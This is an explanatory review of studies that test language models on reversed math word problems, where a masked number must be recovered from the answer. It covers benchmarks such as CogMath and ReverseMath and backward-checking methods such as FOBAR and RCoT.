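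The check is fallible, so Deb and colleagues use Bayes' rule to weigh it against the votes. Let π be the share of the nine answers that agree on a value. Let *s* be the chance that the check accepts a correct value, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the check accepts the value, the probability that it is correct is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

If the check rejects the value, 1 − *s* and 1 − *f* replace *s* and *f*. The method picks the value with the highest probability.

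In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 accepted 75.9% of correct values and 7.4% of wrong ones. Suppose Leila's $100 is missing, four of the nine answers are 50, three are 100, and the other two are different again. A majority vote would choose 50, perhaps because the model forgot to double. But if Leila had $50, Ali would end up with $46, not $71. If the check rejects 50 and accepts 100, the formula gives 50 a probability of 17% and 100 a probability of 84%. (They add up to slightly more than 100% because the method evaluates each value separately.)

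These error rates are probably too favorable. Deb and colleagues made the wrong values by multiplying the correct one by a number from 2 to 10, and such large errors are easy to notice. A model's real mistakes are often closer to the correct value. For the combined method, they sensibly estimated the rates from the models' own answers to 100 problems they had set aside.

On the remaining GSM8K problems, the best single method scored 48.6%, a majority vote over the nine answers scored 58.3%, and the full method scored 65.3%. So the extra attempts contributed more than the check did. On MultiArith, the vote alone reached 92.0%, and the check added only 0.6 points.

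Deb and colleagues point out that the combined method beats GPT-3.5's forward accuracy. This doesn't show that the backward direction is easier, because the forward score comes from one attempt per problem, without an equation solver or a check. But the same model scored 10.8% and 65.3% on nearly the same questions, so the lower figure is a poor measure of what the model could do.

### From 38.6% to 82.8%

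GPT-4's score changed about as much between papers. In CogMath, Liu and colleagues reported that it scored 82.8% on backward questions from the same GSM8K test set, more than twice the 38.6% reported in 2023. CogMath's wording is much clearer. In the problem about Ali and Leila, CogMath calls the missing number α, explains that it is the amount of money Leila had, and ends by asking for α if Ali now has $71.

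CogMath also chose and screened its questions differently, and it doesn't state which version of GPT-4 it tested. GPT-3.5's forward score was 83.8% in CogMath but 58.4% in Deb and colleagues' study, so either the model or the way of prompting it must have improved considerably. GPT-4's forward score rose by only 2.6 points, while its backward score rose by 44.2. Given how much an *x* helped GPT-3.5, wording is probably the largest single cause of the backward gain. Testing one version of GPT-4 with both wordings would settle this, but neither paper does so.

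Another solution is to rewrite the whole problem so that it asks for the missing number naturally. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) does this for every GSM8K test problem, as one of eight ways it varies each problem. In the reversed version of the problem about Janet's ducks, she sells her remaining eggs "for a certain amount" each and makes $18 a day, and the question is how much each egg costs.

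Good rewrites are hard to produce automatically. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts, and only 29.8% of its reversed problems passed a human check, compared with at least 75.8% for each of the other seven changes. Human annotators corrected the drafts that failed. CogMath's backward questions passed a similar check much more often, but replacing a number with a letter is a simpler task.

Models still did noticeably worse on the corrected problems than on the originals, so confusing wording can't explain the whole drop. People had much less trouble. Three annotators solved 98.75% of a sample that included all eight kinds of problem. Reversed problems made up an eighth of the sample, so the annotators must have solved at least 90% of them.

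In one of its failures, GPT-4 reversed the problem correctly but made a mistake afterward. A baker needs 2 cups of flour for a dozen cookies. She has 11 cups, bakes 36 cookies today, and wants to know how many she can bake tomorrow. GPT-4 correctly found that she would have 5 cups left, enough for two and a half dozen. It then treated baking half a dozen as impossible, rounded down, and answered 24 instead of 30.

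### Training on backward questions

To improve small open models, Yu and colleagues tested and trained them on backward questions. Their test contains 1,270 backward questions made from GSM8K, in two wordings. In one problem, James buys *x* packs of beef. One wording turns the original question into a statement that he paid 110, followed by a question about the value of *x*. The other keeps "How much did he pay?" and adds that the answer is 110. Existing models with about 7 billion parameters did much worse on these questions than on the forward ones.

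As a remedy, the researchers built a training set of 395,000 examples from the GSM8K and MATH training problems, including 110,000 backward questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct number. Models trained on this set improved markedly at backward questions. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, because the training examples used the same two wordings as the test.

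Training on backward examples improved accuracy on forward problems. Llama-2-7B solved 60.6% of the forward test problems after training on forward examples from GSM8K, and 64.4% when Yu and colleagues added the backward examples. The second model also had more training data, but another experiment suggests that quantity wasn't the main reason for the gain. Adding 20,000 more forward examples to a set of 80,000 improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. Adding 20,000 paraphrased questions instead improved it by 0.4 points, and adding 20,000 backward examples improved it by 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on the wording. So practice at working backward seems to have helped the model solve ordinary problems. Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the greater variety of the questions.

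They also link the models' weakness to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The resemblance is loose, because the reversal curse is about recalling a fact from training, whereas a backward question normally includes all the information needed to solve it.

Researchers are still working on this kind of training. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) identifies 171 "backward questions" in GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME competition, and finds that smaller open models do poorly on them and often run out of space before they finish. But the paper uses the term for problems that are easier to solve by starting from the goal, whether or not they have a masked number.

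### Hiding phrases and whole questions

Deb and colleagues also hid a phrase instead of a number in 100 GSM8K problems. In one, a football team plays 22 games and wins 15, and the phrase between these two facts is hidden. The original phrase was "They won 8 more than they lost", but many others would fit, so a person had to mark the replies. GPT-3.5 filled the blank with "They won 15 games", which fits but requires no reasoning.

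The researchers counted such replies as correct. With ordinary written reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 22%, and 14 of its 22 correct replies just restated the answer this way. The combined method scored about 61%, and restatements accounted for only about 5 of those points.

In *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2025) extend the idea to nine benchmarks, including some with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They give models from 2023, such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, two kinds of test. One of them, "Hiding", removes one part of a problem. For mathematics problems, they use Deb and colleagues' rule to choose which number to remove, but they replace it with an X and begin with an instruction to fill in the blank.

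With no worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 33.8% on the GSM8K problems in this format, close to the 36.1% it scored when Deb and colleagues had it restate problems with *x*. Five examples with written reasoning raised the score only to 34.5%. Having the model paraphrase the problem first, again with five examples, raised it to 56.7%. Combining paraphrasing with repeated rounds of self-correction raised it to 66.2%, about the same as the score for Deb and colleagues' combined method. Different versions of GPT-3.5 may account for some of this, but the wording clearly matters in both studies.

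For multiple-choice questions, Ranaldi and Pucci hide a noun and accept only an exact match. Models' performance dropped less on these questions than on mathematics problems, perhaps because the answer options provide clues. But usually more than one noun fits. If the question is "Where would you put a ___ after reading it?" and the answer is "on a shelf", the missing word could be "book" or "magazine".

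Their "Blanking" test removes the whole question, and the model has to reconstruct it from the remaining context and a worked answer. The score measures how similar the new question is to the original, and models usually did well. However, people and models often begin a solution by restating the problem. In the paper's example, Henry makes two stops on a bike trip, and the worked answer begins with the goal of finding the distance between them. A model can turn that sentence into the missing question without reasoning backward, and Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge that the worked answers may contain key parts of the question.

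To investigate, they gave models worked answers written by other models. GPT-3.5 scored 85.4 on GSM8K with its own solutions and 92.5 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's solutions can also restate the question, so this test doesn't remove the problem. If anything, the higher score suggests that success depended heavily on how much of the question the worked answer revealed.

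## ReverseMath: reversed problems made from existing benchmarks

People had to correct most of the reversed problems that GPT-4 drafted for GSM-Plus. In May 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues released *ReverseMath*, a method in which a language model rewrites each problem and then tries to solve the new version, with no human check. They applied it to six benchmarks and gave 20 open models both versions of every problem. Most models did slightly worse on the reversed school problems than on the originals, but 14 of the 20 did better on one set of reversed competition problems.

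Guo, You and colleagues had already reversed mathematics problems in 2024, in *Exploring Reversal Mathematical Reasoning Ability for Large Language Models*. Zhao and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that models fail the reversed versions of many problems they solve correctly. Their own work mainly adds an easier way to make such problems and a closer look at the problems where answers change from right to wrong.

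### How a problem is reversed

One of the source problems in ReverseMath is to count the ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of the 3 people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit next to each other and rotations count as the same arrangement. The other four people can sit in 6 ways, and these three can then take separate gaps between them in 24 ways, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144.

A program finds the numbers in the text and masks one at random. It then adds the original answer as a fact and a question asking for the masked number. The text still contains the original question, much as in Deb and colleagues' format. Google's Gemini-3-Flash then rewrites it as an ordinary problem with a single question. If the program masked the 7, the new problem might read, "Some people sit around a table. There are 144 arrangements in which Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are all apart. How many people are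 there?"

Finally, Gemini-3-Flash gets the new problem without the masked number and tries to solve it. It can reject the problem if several answers fit or the text gives the number away. If the program had masked the 3, for example, a reader could recover it by counting the names. If Gemini-3-Flash gives an answer, the method keeps the problem only when that answer equals the masked number. Otherwise the method tries again, if necessary with a different number from the same problem.

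This check is stricter than CogMath's, where the judge was given the hidden number. A solver without that number is more likely to find others that also fit. But the same model writes and checks the problems, so it could misread its own text the same way twice.

The method reversed nearly every problem. It worked on 96 of 100 problems from GSM8K, all 100 from MATH-500, and all 1,100 from MGSM, which has grade-school problems in 11 languages. It also worked on 176 of 180 from AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with everyday knowledge, and on 28 of 30 from each of two years of AIME, a difficult American school competition.

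### Gains and losses on six benchmarks

Each model answered each problem ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for six of the 20 models on the original and reversed problems. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, and the largest of the 20 has 70 billion parameters, so none is nearly as capable as the strongest models of late 2026.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-32B | Nemotron-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
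|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.2 → 19.0 | 52.1 → 41.4 | 93.5 → 93.8 | 96.4 → 95.6 | 93.2 → 89.0 | 96.6 → 96.5 |
| MGSM | 11.8 → 9.8 | 36.9 → 29.5 | 85.3 → 88.5 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 73.1 → 73.8 | 84.2 → 87.4 |
| MATH-500 | 14.9 → 11.8 | 29.7 → 31.6 | 74.2 → 71.4 | 65.1 → 67.9 | 54.4 → 47.8 | 69.0 → 74.2 |
| AgentCoMa | 18.3 → 14.8 | 15.2 → 14.2 | 49.9 → 53.3 | 61.0 → 54.3 | 71.3 → 43.8 | 75.0 → 60.5 |
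| AIME 2024 | 0.4 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 1.1 | 20.7 → 33.2 | 12.1 → 18.2 | 32.5 → 21.1 | 56.8 → 37.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 → 7.9 | 0.4 → 11.1 | 14.3 → 46.4 | 4.6 → 36.8 | 20.0 → 13.6 | 41.8 → 28.9 |

On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed problems, but only the weaker ones lost much. Even their losses were small compared with those measured in 2023. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, while GPT-3.5 lost more than four times as many points in Deb and colleagues' test, whose problems were worded less clearly.

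#### Answers cut short

DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, lost 19.3 points on AIME 2024, the largest drop on that benchmark. This may be partly because its responses were cut off before it finished. Zhao and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write) on AIME problems and 4,096 on all others.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, tested what appears to be the same model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Its responses to AIME 2024 averaged 10,500 tokens, well over the limit in Zhao and colleagues' study. It scored 92.6% on MATH-500, compared with 69.0% on that study's sample of original MATH-500 problems. So the lower limit probably cut off many responses before they reached an answer. If reversed problems need slightly longer responses, a model could lose points on them without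 being any worse at reasoning backward.

The results for AIME 2024 fit this explanation. All nine models from the DeepSeek, Nemotron and Qwen3 families, which tend to reason at length, did worse on the reversed problems. Eight of the other eleven models did better.

Short answers may have scored low partly because of how they were marked. Llama3.2-3B scored 48.1% on the original GSM8K problems in Zhao and colleagues' test and 77.7% in Liu, Li and colleagues' test, where its responses averaged only 205 tokens. In the second study, another model looked for the final answer whenever a response didn't put it in the required format. Stricter marking of format in the first study could account for some of the difference, in which case that study counted some correct answers as wrong.

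#### Why reversed AIME problems could be easier

The gains on AIME 2025 are harder to explain. Gemma3-12B's accuracy rose from 14.3% on the original problems to 46.4% on the reversed ones, and Mistral-7B's rose from 0% to 7.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems exaggerate the changes. But all eleven models outside the three long-reasoning families improved, which is too consistent to be random variation in their responses.

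Because there are only 28 reversed problems, three easy ones could also add almost 11 points to every model's score.

Some reversed problems may be easy because the masked number is easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains, so a guess almost never succeeds, but the numbers in a problem's text are often much smaller. A model that couldn't count the seating arrangements would be unlikely to guess 144, but it might well guess that 7 people are at the table. A better solver could work out the formula and try different values, finding that six people give 12 arrangements, seven give 144, and eight give 1,440.

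Memorization of the original text is a less likely cause. Mistral-7B came out in 2023 and the Llama and Qwen2.5 models in 2024, before the AIME 2025 exam in February 2025. The exam's problems can't have been in their training data, yet all of these models improved.

The verification step also favors easier questions. A reversed problem is kept only if Gemini-3-Flash solves it, but the original problems didn't have to pass that test. The bias comes mostly from which number is hidden. If hiding one number makes a problem too hard for Gemini-3-Flash, the method tries another, so the version it keeps will tend to be easier than a random one. Dropping two problems from each year can't explain the gains, because the published AIME scores are all consistent with averages over the same 28 problems in both directions.

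Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check may throw out valid hard problems, but they treat this as a waste of good problems and not as a bias in the comparison. They don't report how often the first choice of number failed. Gemini-3-Flash is much stronger than the tested models, so it may have rejected few problems just because they were hard, and I wouldn't expect selection alone to account for a 32-point gain.

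The verification step used a stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash. On every benchmark, it recovered the masked number in at least one version of 93% or more of the problems. This rate isn't comparable with the other scores, because the model could try several versions of each problem. There don't seem to be any published scores on reversed problems for the strongest models of 2026.

### Problems lost and gained

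Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model solves the same problems in both versions. Zhao and colleagues therefore marked each version of a problem right or wrong by the majority of the model's ten responses, then sorted the problems into four groups: right on both versions, right only on the original, right only on the reversed version, and wrong on both.

On MATH-500, the models solved an average of 51.7% of the original problems and 53.9% of the reversed ones. But 13.5% of the problems went from right to wrong, so roughly 16% must have gone from wrong to right. The outcome therefore changed for almost 30% of the problems, although the average rose by only about two points. The relative pass rate, the share of originally solved problems that the models also solved in reverse, was about 74%.

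Some of these changes are due to chance. As in CogMath, there is no unchanged repeat of the original problems to show how many.

#### Failures that run in families

Zhao and colleagues compared the right-to-wrong cases between pairs of models to find out whether the cases follow a pattern. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of problems in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one. If one model's set contains problems 1, 2 and 3 and another's contains 2, 3 and 4, the sets share two of four problems, so the similarity is 0.5.

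On MATH-500, the average similarity was 0.38 between models from the same family and 0.18 between models from different families. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain this gap, because hard problems should be equally hard for every family. They suggest several possible causes, including shared training data and memorized answers.

Memorized answers don't explain the pattern very well on the benchmarks where it is clearest. The contrast was largest on AIME 2025, at 0.40 within families and 0.10 between them, even though the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models all came out before that exam. On the much older GSM8K, the figures were 0.14 and 0.10, and the difference was not statistically significant.

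Another, simpler explanation is that a model can lose only the problems it originally solved, and related models tend to solve the same ones. They also tend to write answers of similar length, so the token limit would cut them off on similar problems.

### Changing the numbers or changing the question

Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable numbers. In a GSM-Symbolic version of the Ali and Leila problem, Ali might start with $30 instead of $21, but the question would still be how much he ends up with.

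ReverseMath also counts how many of the problems that a model still solved after the numbers changed it then failed after reversal. There were many more failures, both with the rewritten problems and with the unpolished versions that still contained two questions. The paper concludes that a model that can cope with new numbers doesn't necessarily cope with a new unknown.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased toward it. It keeps only the problems that a model solved on the first test, so a second test can only add failures. Even a second set of changed numbers would add some. A fairer comparison would also take the reversed problems that a model solved and count how many it failed when only the numbers changed.

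### Giving the old answer to a new question

The most direct evidence for memorization would be a model giving the original answer even though the problem now asks for something else. Zhao and colleagues call this answer anchoring. In the seating problem, it would mean answering 144 when asked for the number of people.

The models rarely gave the original answer to a reversed problem. They did so in 1.4% of responses for GSM8K, 2.9% for MATH-500, 1.1% for AIME 2024 and 0.4% for AIME 2025. Zhao and colleagues point out that the rates are generally lower for newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

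The two AIME sets make the fairest comparison, because their answers have the same format. The rates correspond to about 62 and 22 of the 5,600 responses to each set, so a couple of unusual problems could account for the difference. Comparisons between other benchmarks are less reliable, since the answers in GSM8K and MATH-500 are often small numbers, which a model can more easily give by accident.

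Wording had a larger effect than the age of the benchmark. The rate was 5.7% with the unpolished GSM8K versions, four times the rate with the rewritten ones. Both versions came from the same source problems, so the models had the same opportunity to memorize the answers. But the unpolished text still includes the original question, and a model that answers that question by mistake will give the original answer.

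GSM-Symbolic problems ask for the same kind of quantity as the originals, and models gave the original answer to 1.8% of them, slightly more often than to the rewritten reversals. Zhao and colleagues write that reversal produces higher rates, but this is true only of the reversals before they were rewritten.

A reversed problem also states the original answer as a fact, so a model that can't solve it may copy that answer from the text. Counting how often models copy the other numbers in the problem would help distinguish copying from memory.

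In one of the paper's examples, the original answer is 20 and the correct answer to the reversed problem is −1. The model calculates that Harry gets 101 feet and that 100 − 101 = −1. It then writes that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, and gives 20 as its answer. The last calculation should give 99, so the model seems to have fitted it to an answer of 20. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a "previously favored target value". They may be right, but the 20 could have come from the problem itself, and doubting a negative number of feet is reasonable.

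Anchoring on the original answer can't explain many of the failures, although Zhao and colleagues say it causes many failures on problems of this kind. On MATH-500, only 1.5% of the right-to-wrong cases ended in the original answer. The highest rates were for the MGSM problems in Swahili (3.7%), Telugu (2.7%) and Bengali (2.3%). The models also solved the fewest original problems in those three languages, which suggests misreading at least as much as memory.

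Difficulty is better supported as a cause of right-to-wrong cases, at least on MATH-500. Zhao and colleagues rate a reversed problem's difficulty by the share of responses, across models, that get it wrong. On MATH-500, the average difficulty was 0.72 for right-to-wrong cases, while it would be about 0.46 for all reversed problems. On AIME 2024, the average for right-to-wrong cases was 0.79, but nearly all the reversed problems were hard, with an overall average of about 0.82.

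A model could also have memorized a problem without producing the original answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. By analogy, a model that has memorized the seating problem might not recall the 7 when given the 144, but might recognize it after trying a few numbers. Reversal would then reduce, but not eliminate, the advantage of having seen the problem.

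Zhao and colleagues are more cautious when discussing limitations. They call their analysis of memorization "suggestive rather than conclusive" and note that confirming it would require access to the models' training data.

### Training on reversed problems

Zhao and colleagues also used reversed problems to train four small models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. They trained one version of each model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and their reversals, and another on the original 1,000 problems twice to keep the amount of data equal.

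They compared both versions with the untrained model on the six original benchmarks, making 24 comparisons. Training with reversals gave the best score in 14 of them, including two ties. If the three versions were equally good, each would come first in about eight. Llama3.1-8B had the largest gain, from 36.9% to 41.4% on MGSM, and Qwen2.5-3B rose from 45.6% to 48.5% on MATH-500.

Many of the other gains were tiny. Mistral-7B's improvement on AIME 2024, from 0.4% to 0.7%, is one more correct response out of 280. Zhao and colleagues also chose which stage of training to use based on scores on the test benchmark, which favors the trained models over the untrained ones.

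The experiment mildly supports Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that practice on backward questions helps with forward ones. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues didn't compare reversals with paraphrases, so the benefit could come from having more varied problems. They also don't report the trained models' scores on reversed problems, where the training would be most likely to help.

### Reversing a step instead of the whole problem

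Liu, Li and colleagues tested a broader kind of reversal in September 2026. Their test set, BQ, has 300 problems, divided equally among three types. For Ali and Leila, the types could look like this:

- **Condition-swap:** Ali ends up with $71. How much did Leila have?
- **Reverse-intermediate:** Leila gave Ali $50, which was half of her money. How much did she have?
- **Error-diagnosis:** A solution claims that Ali gets $100 from Leila and ends up with $121. Where is the mistake?

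Only the first is a backward question about the whole problem. The second mixes a backward question with an intermediate-step question, because it starts from a step inside the solution and asks what must have been true for that step to hold. This kind of question is easy to write badly. For example, if the problem left out the word "half", Leila could have given Ali a quarter of $200.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write training problems of these types and told it to give each one a unique solution. DeepSeek-R1 then checked each problem by judging whether its answer satisfied the question. Like CogMath's check, this can miss a second answer that is also correct.

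Scores on BQ ranged from 19.3% for Llama-3.2-1b to 91.3% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Liu, Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for the three types, so we can't tell whether reversing a step was harder than reversing a whole problem. Every model's BQ score was within nine points of its MATH-500 score, and the two Llama models did slightly better on BQ. For these models, the new questions seem to measure much the same ability as ordinary ones.

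Liu, Li and colleagues also trained models to choose between forward and backward reasoning. Their best model, based on Qwen3-14b, reasoned backward on 79% of the BQ problems and scored 93.0%, compared with 90.3% for the original Qwen3-14b, a difference of eight problems out of 300. The trained model's responses were longer, averaging 4,852 tokens against 3,022, even though the training also rewarded short answers.

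Such a small difference is less surprising because a solver can write an equation instead of undoing the steps, as with Ali and Leila. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers start again from 0 after 10. Adding 3 to an unknown number *x* and then adding 1 gives 3. The forward solution follows the steps in their original order to get *x* + 4 = 3, so *x* is 10. Undoing the steps one by one gives the same answer.

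## Checking an answer by working back to the question

The backward questions in these benchmarks supply the correct answer. A backward question can also supply an answer that the model has just produced, which may be wrong. If the model then recovers the masked number, that is evidence for its answer. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because the masked number comes from the original problem. Backward questions are therefore useful for choosing among several answers from the same model.

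Suppose a model has given two answers to the Ali and Leila problem, 71 and 121. To test 71, a program masks Leila's $100 and states that Ali now has $71. As before, this leads back to $100, so 71 passes. To test 121, the program states that Ali now has $121. That would mean he gained $100 and Leila had $200. She had $100 in the original problem, so 121 fails.

A wrong answer always fails the check if the backward reasoning is correct. If Leila has $100, Ali can only end up with $71, so no valid reasoning can lead from 121 back to 100. But a correct answer can also fail if more than one number fits the blank, as in the bus problem.

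### Self-Verification

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The model answers the problem five times, with some randomness, which may produce several different answers.
2. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the question as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
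3. A program replaces a number in the problem with X, adds the statement, and asks for X. It does this for each number in turn.
4. The model answers each of these backward questions ten times.
5. The candidate that leads to the most correct recoveries wins.

Masking every number in turn matters because some numbers don't affect the answer, so the model couldn't work them out even from a correct answer.

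With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, Self-Verification raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8%, the score with a single attempt at each problem, to 65.1%. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, reached 78.0% without any backward questions. Using the backward check to choose between the two most common answers raised this only to 78.3%, and the gain over self-consistency was less than half a percentage point on all eight datasets.

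The backward check did better than guessing, but by less than the argument about 71 and 121 might suggest. On 601 GSM8K problems, the candidates included both the correct answer and at least one wrong one. On these problems, the backward check chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the model's single most likely answer and 36% for choosing at random.

### FOBAR

Self-Verification doesn't use how many times the model gave each answer. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed FOBAR, which combines this vote count with the backward check. FOBAR replaces a number in the question with *x* and, without rewriting the rest, adds a sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for *x*.

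Rewriting can introduce mistakes. In one problem, a class has 50 students, of whom 10 like baking, 5 like basketball, and the rest like video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, which leaves 25 who like video games. When the model rewrote the problem for Self-Verification, it replaced "music" with "video games" in that comparison. The rewritten problem contradicted itself because it implied that 10 students like video games but gave the answer as 25.

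For each candidate answer *c*, FOBAR calculates two shares. The forward share *F*(*c*) is the fraction of forward attempts that gave *c*. For the backward share, let *Z*(*c*) be the number of times the model recovers a masked number when *c* is supplied. Then

*B*(*c*) = (*Z*(*c*) + ε) / (sum of *Z* over all candidates + ε × number of candidates)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final score is proportional to

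*F*(*c*)^α × *B*(*c*)^(1 − α)

The score depends only on the vote when α = 1 and only on the backward check when α = 0. Jiang and colleagues use α = 0.5, which makes the score the square root of *F* × *B*.

One of their examples asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The correct answer is 21, but 60% of the forward attempts gave 23, which is the middle number. If 23 were the smallest, the sum would be 23 + 25 + 27 = 75, so a model that reasons correctly won't get back to 69. The backward shares were 0.8 for 21 and 0.2 for 23. The scores are √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57 for 21 and √(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.35 for 23, so FOBAR chooses 21 over the majority answer.

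This table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of word problems, for models from 2022 and 2023:

| Model | One attempt | Vote | Backward check | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.6 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

FOBAR's advantage over voting shrank from 2.1 points with the weakest model to 0.3 with GPT-4. GPT-4 already solved about 95% of GSM8K by voting, so these problems were becoming too easy to show much difference.

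The backward check also takes a lot of extra computation. GSM8K problems contain 3.8 numbers on average, and FOBAR has the model solve for each one eight times, or about 30 backward attempts per candidate. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the vote used only ten attempts. Extra votes probably wouldn't have closed the gap, however, because Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy soon stops rising as votes are added.

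No check can choose a correct answer that the model never produced. With a different set of worked examples in the prompt, voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on 505 problems. In 211 of those, none of the attempts was correct, so a perfect check could have fixed only the other 294. FOBAR reduced this number by a net 54, and 35 of those came from SVAMP, where the problems are short. On one of the six datasets, FOBAR failed on one more problem than voting did, so it must sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

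### A misreading that works in both directions

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often models recovered the masked number from correct and incorrect candidates. The models recovered it about twice as often from correct candidates, which supports the method. But if their backward reasoning had been sound, they would almost never have recovered it from incorrect ones.

A wrong answer can pass the backward check if the model misreads the problem in the same way both times. Suppose it reads "half of her $100" as "her $100". Working forward, it adds 100 to 21 and gets 121. Working backward from 121 with the 100 masked, it subtracts 21 and gets 100, which matches the masked number.

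Masking Ali's money instead doesn't help, because 121 − 100 = 21, which also matches. Worse, the correct answer, 71, now fails the check, because the model subtracts 21 and concludes that Leila had $50. If some forward attempts had avoided the misreading and reached 71, the backward check would count against them.

The check catches mistakes the model makes in only one direction, such as adding 21 and 50 to get 81. It misses a misreading of the problem that the model repeats in both directions, because the two results will still agree.

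In one published example, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the model must say how much money she found. The expected answer is 1.9, in dollars, but 30% of text-davinci-003's forward attempts gave 190. If the 4 is masked and the answer is given as 190, a model working in cents can subtract 150 for the 15 dimes and get 40 cents, or 4 dimes. The backward check therefore didn't rule out 190, and scored it slightly higher than 1.9, at 0.57 to 0.43. FOBAR still chose 1.9 because the forward vote favored it strongly enough to outweigh the backward check.

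Masking the misread word would expose the mistake about Leila. If the question says that she gave Ali an unknown fraction of her $100 and that he now has $121, the fraction must be 1, not a half. But FOBAR's masking example leaves such a word unmasked. In it, Jim watches TV for 2 hours and reads for "half as long", 3 times a week for 4 weeks, and the three backward questions mask the 2, the 3 and the 4. Deb and colleagues' rule, which counts "half" as a quantity, could cover this case. It wouldn't help with a misreading that involves no quantity, such as confusing who gave money to whom.

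Wrong candidates can also pass for reasons unrelated to misreading. A model might remember the original problem, or simply guess a plausible number.

### Rebuilding the whole problem

Another method checks directly whether the model misread the problem. In *RCoT* (2023), Xue, Wang and colleagues give the model its own written solution and ask it to reconstruct the problem. The model then lists the conditions in the original and reconstructed problems, compares the conditions one by one, and compares the two questions. If it finds a difference, it gets a description of the difference and revises its solution.

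For example, Mary has 2 potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, has just received 18 more, and will give away 1 from each ledge. The correct answer is 58, but ChatGPT left out the 18 new plants and calculated 80 − 40 = 40. The problem it reconstructed from this solution didn't mention them either, so comparing it with the original could reveal the omission.

The misreading about Leila would probably show up in the same way, because a problem reconstructed from "Leila gave Ali $100" would lack the word "half". The comparison could still miss the error if the model misread the original problem again while listing its conditions.

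An arithmetic slip, on the other hand, leaves no trace in the reconstructed problem. If the solution says that half of 100 is 50 and that 21 + 50 = 81, the model can reconstruct the original problem perfectly. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by type of error, and the results fit this pattern:

| Type of error | Cause found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 6 |
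| Made up or changed a condition | 16 | 31 |
| Misunderstood the question | 5 | 8 |
| Other, such as miscalculation | 0 | 55 |

RCoT found the cause of 26 of the 45 reading errors and none of the other 55 errors. The masked-number check is better than RCoT at catching arithmetic errors, because working backward from a wrong answer rarely gives the right value for the masked number. Using both checks might therefore catch more errors than using either one alone.

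On GSM8K, RCoT raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.0%. Averaged over seven datasets, one round of RCoT scored 79.4% and a vote over 30 attempts scored 83.5%, but RCoT used only a third as much text. Three rounds of RCoT combined with voting scored 84.5%, about one point higher than the vote over 30 attempts, and used about the same amount of text.

Better detection would have helped much more. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 94.6% when people wrote the feedback on its reading errors, and it reached 86.3% when they said only that an answer was wrong.

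### A model that reads from right to left

Language models normally learn to predict each word from the words before it, but Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained one to predict each word from the words after it. Given a solution, such a model can estimate how likely the original question is to come before that solution.

The researchers had ordinary models write 64 solutions to each problem and used LEDOM to choose among them. Each solution *y* to a question *x* gets the score

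*P*(*y* given *x*)^(1 − λ) × *P*(*x* given *y*)^λ

The ordinary model supplies the first probability and LEDOM the second, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula has the same form as FOBAR's, but *P*(*x* given *y*) is the probability of the question's entire text instead of a count of recovered numbers.

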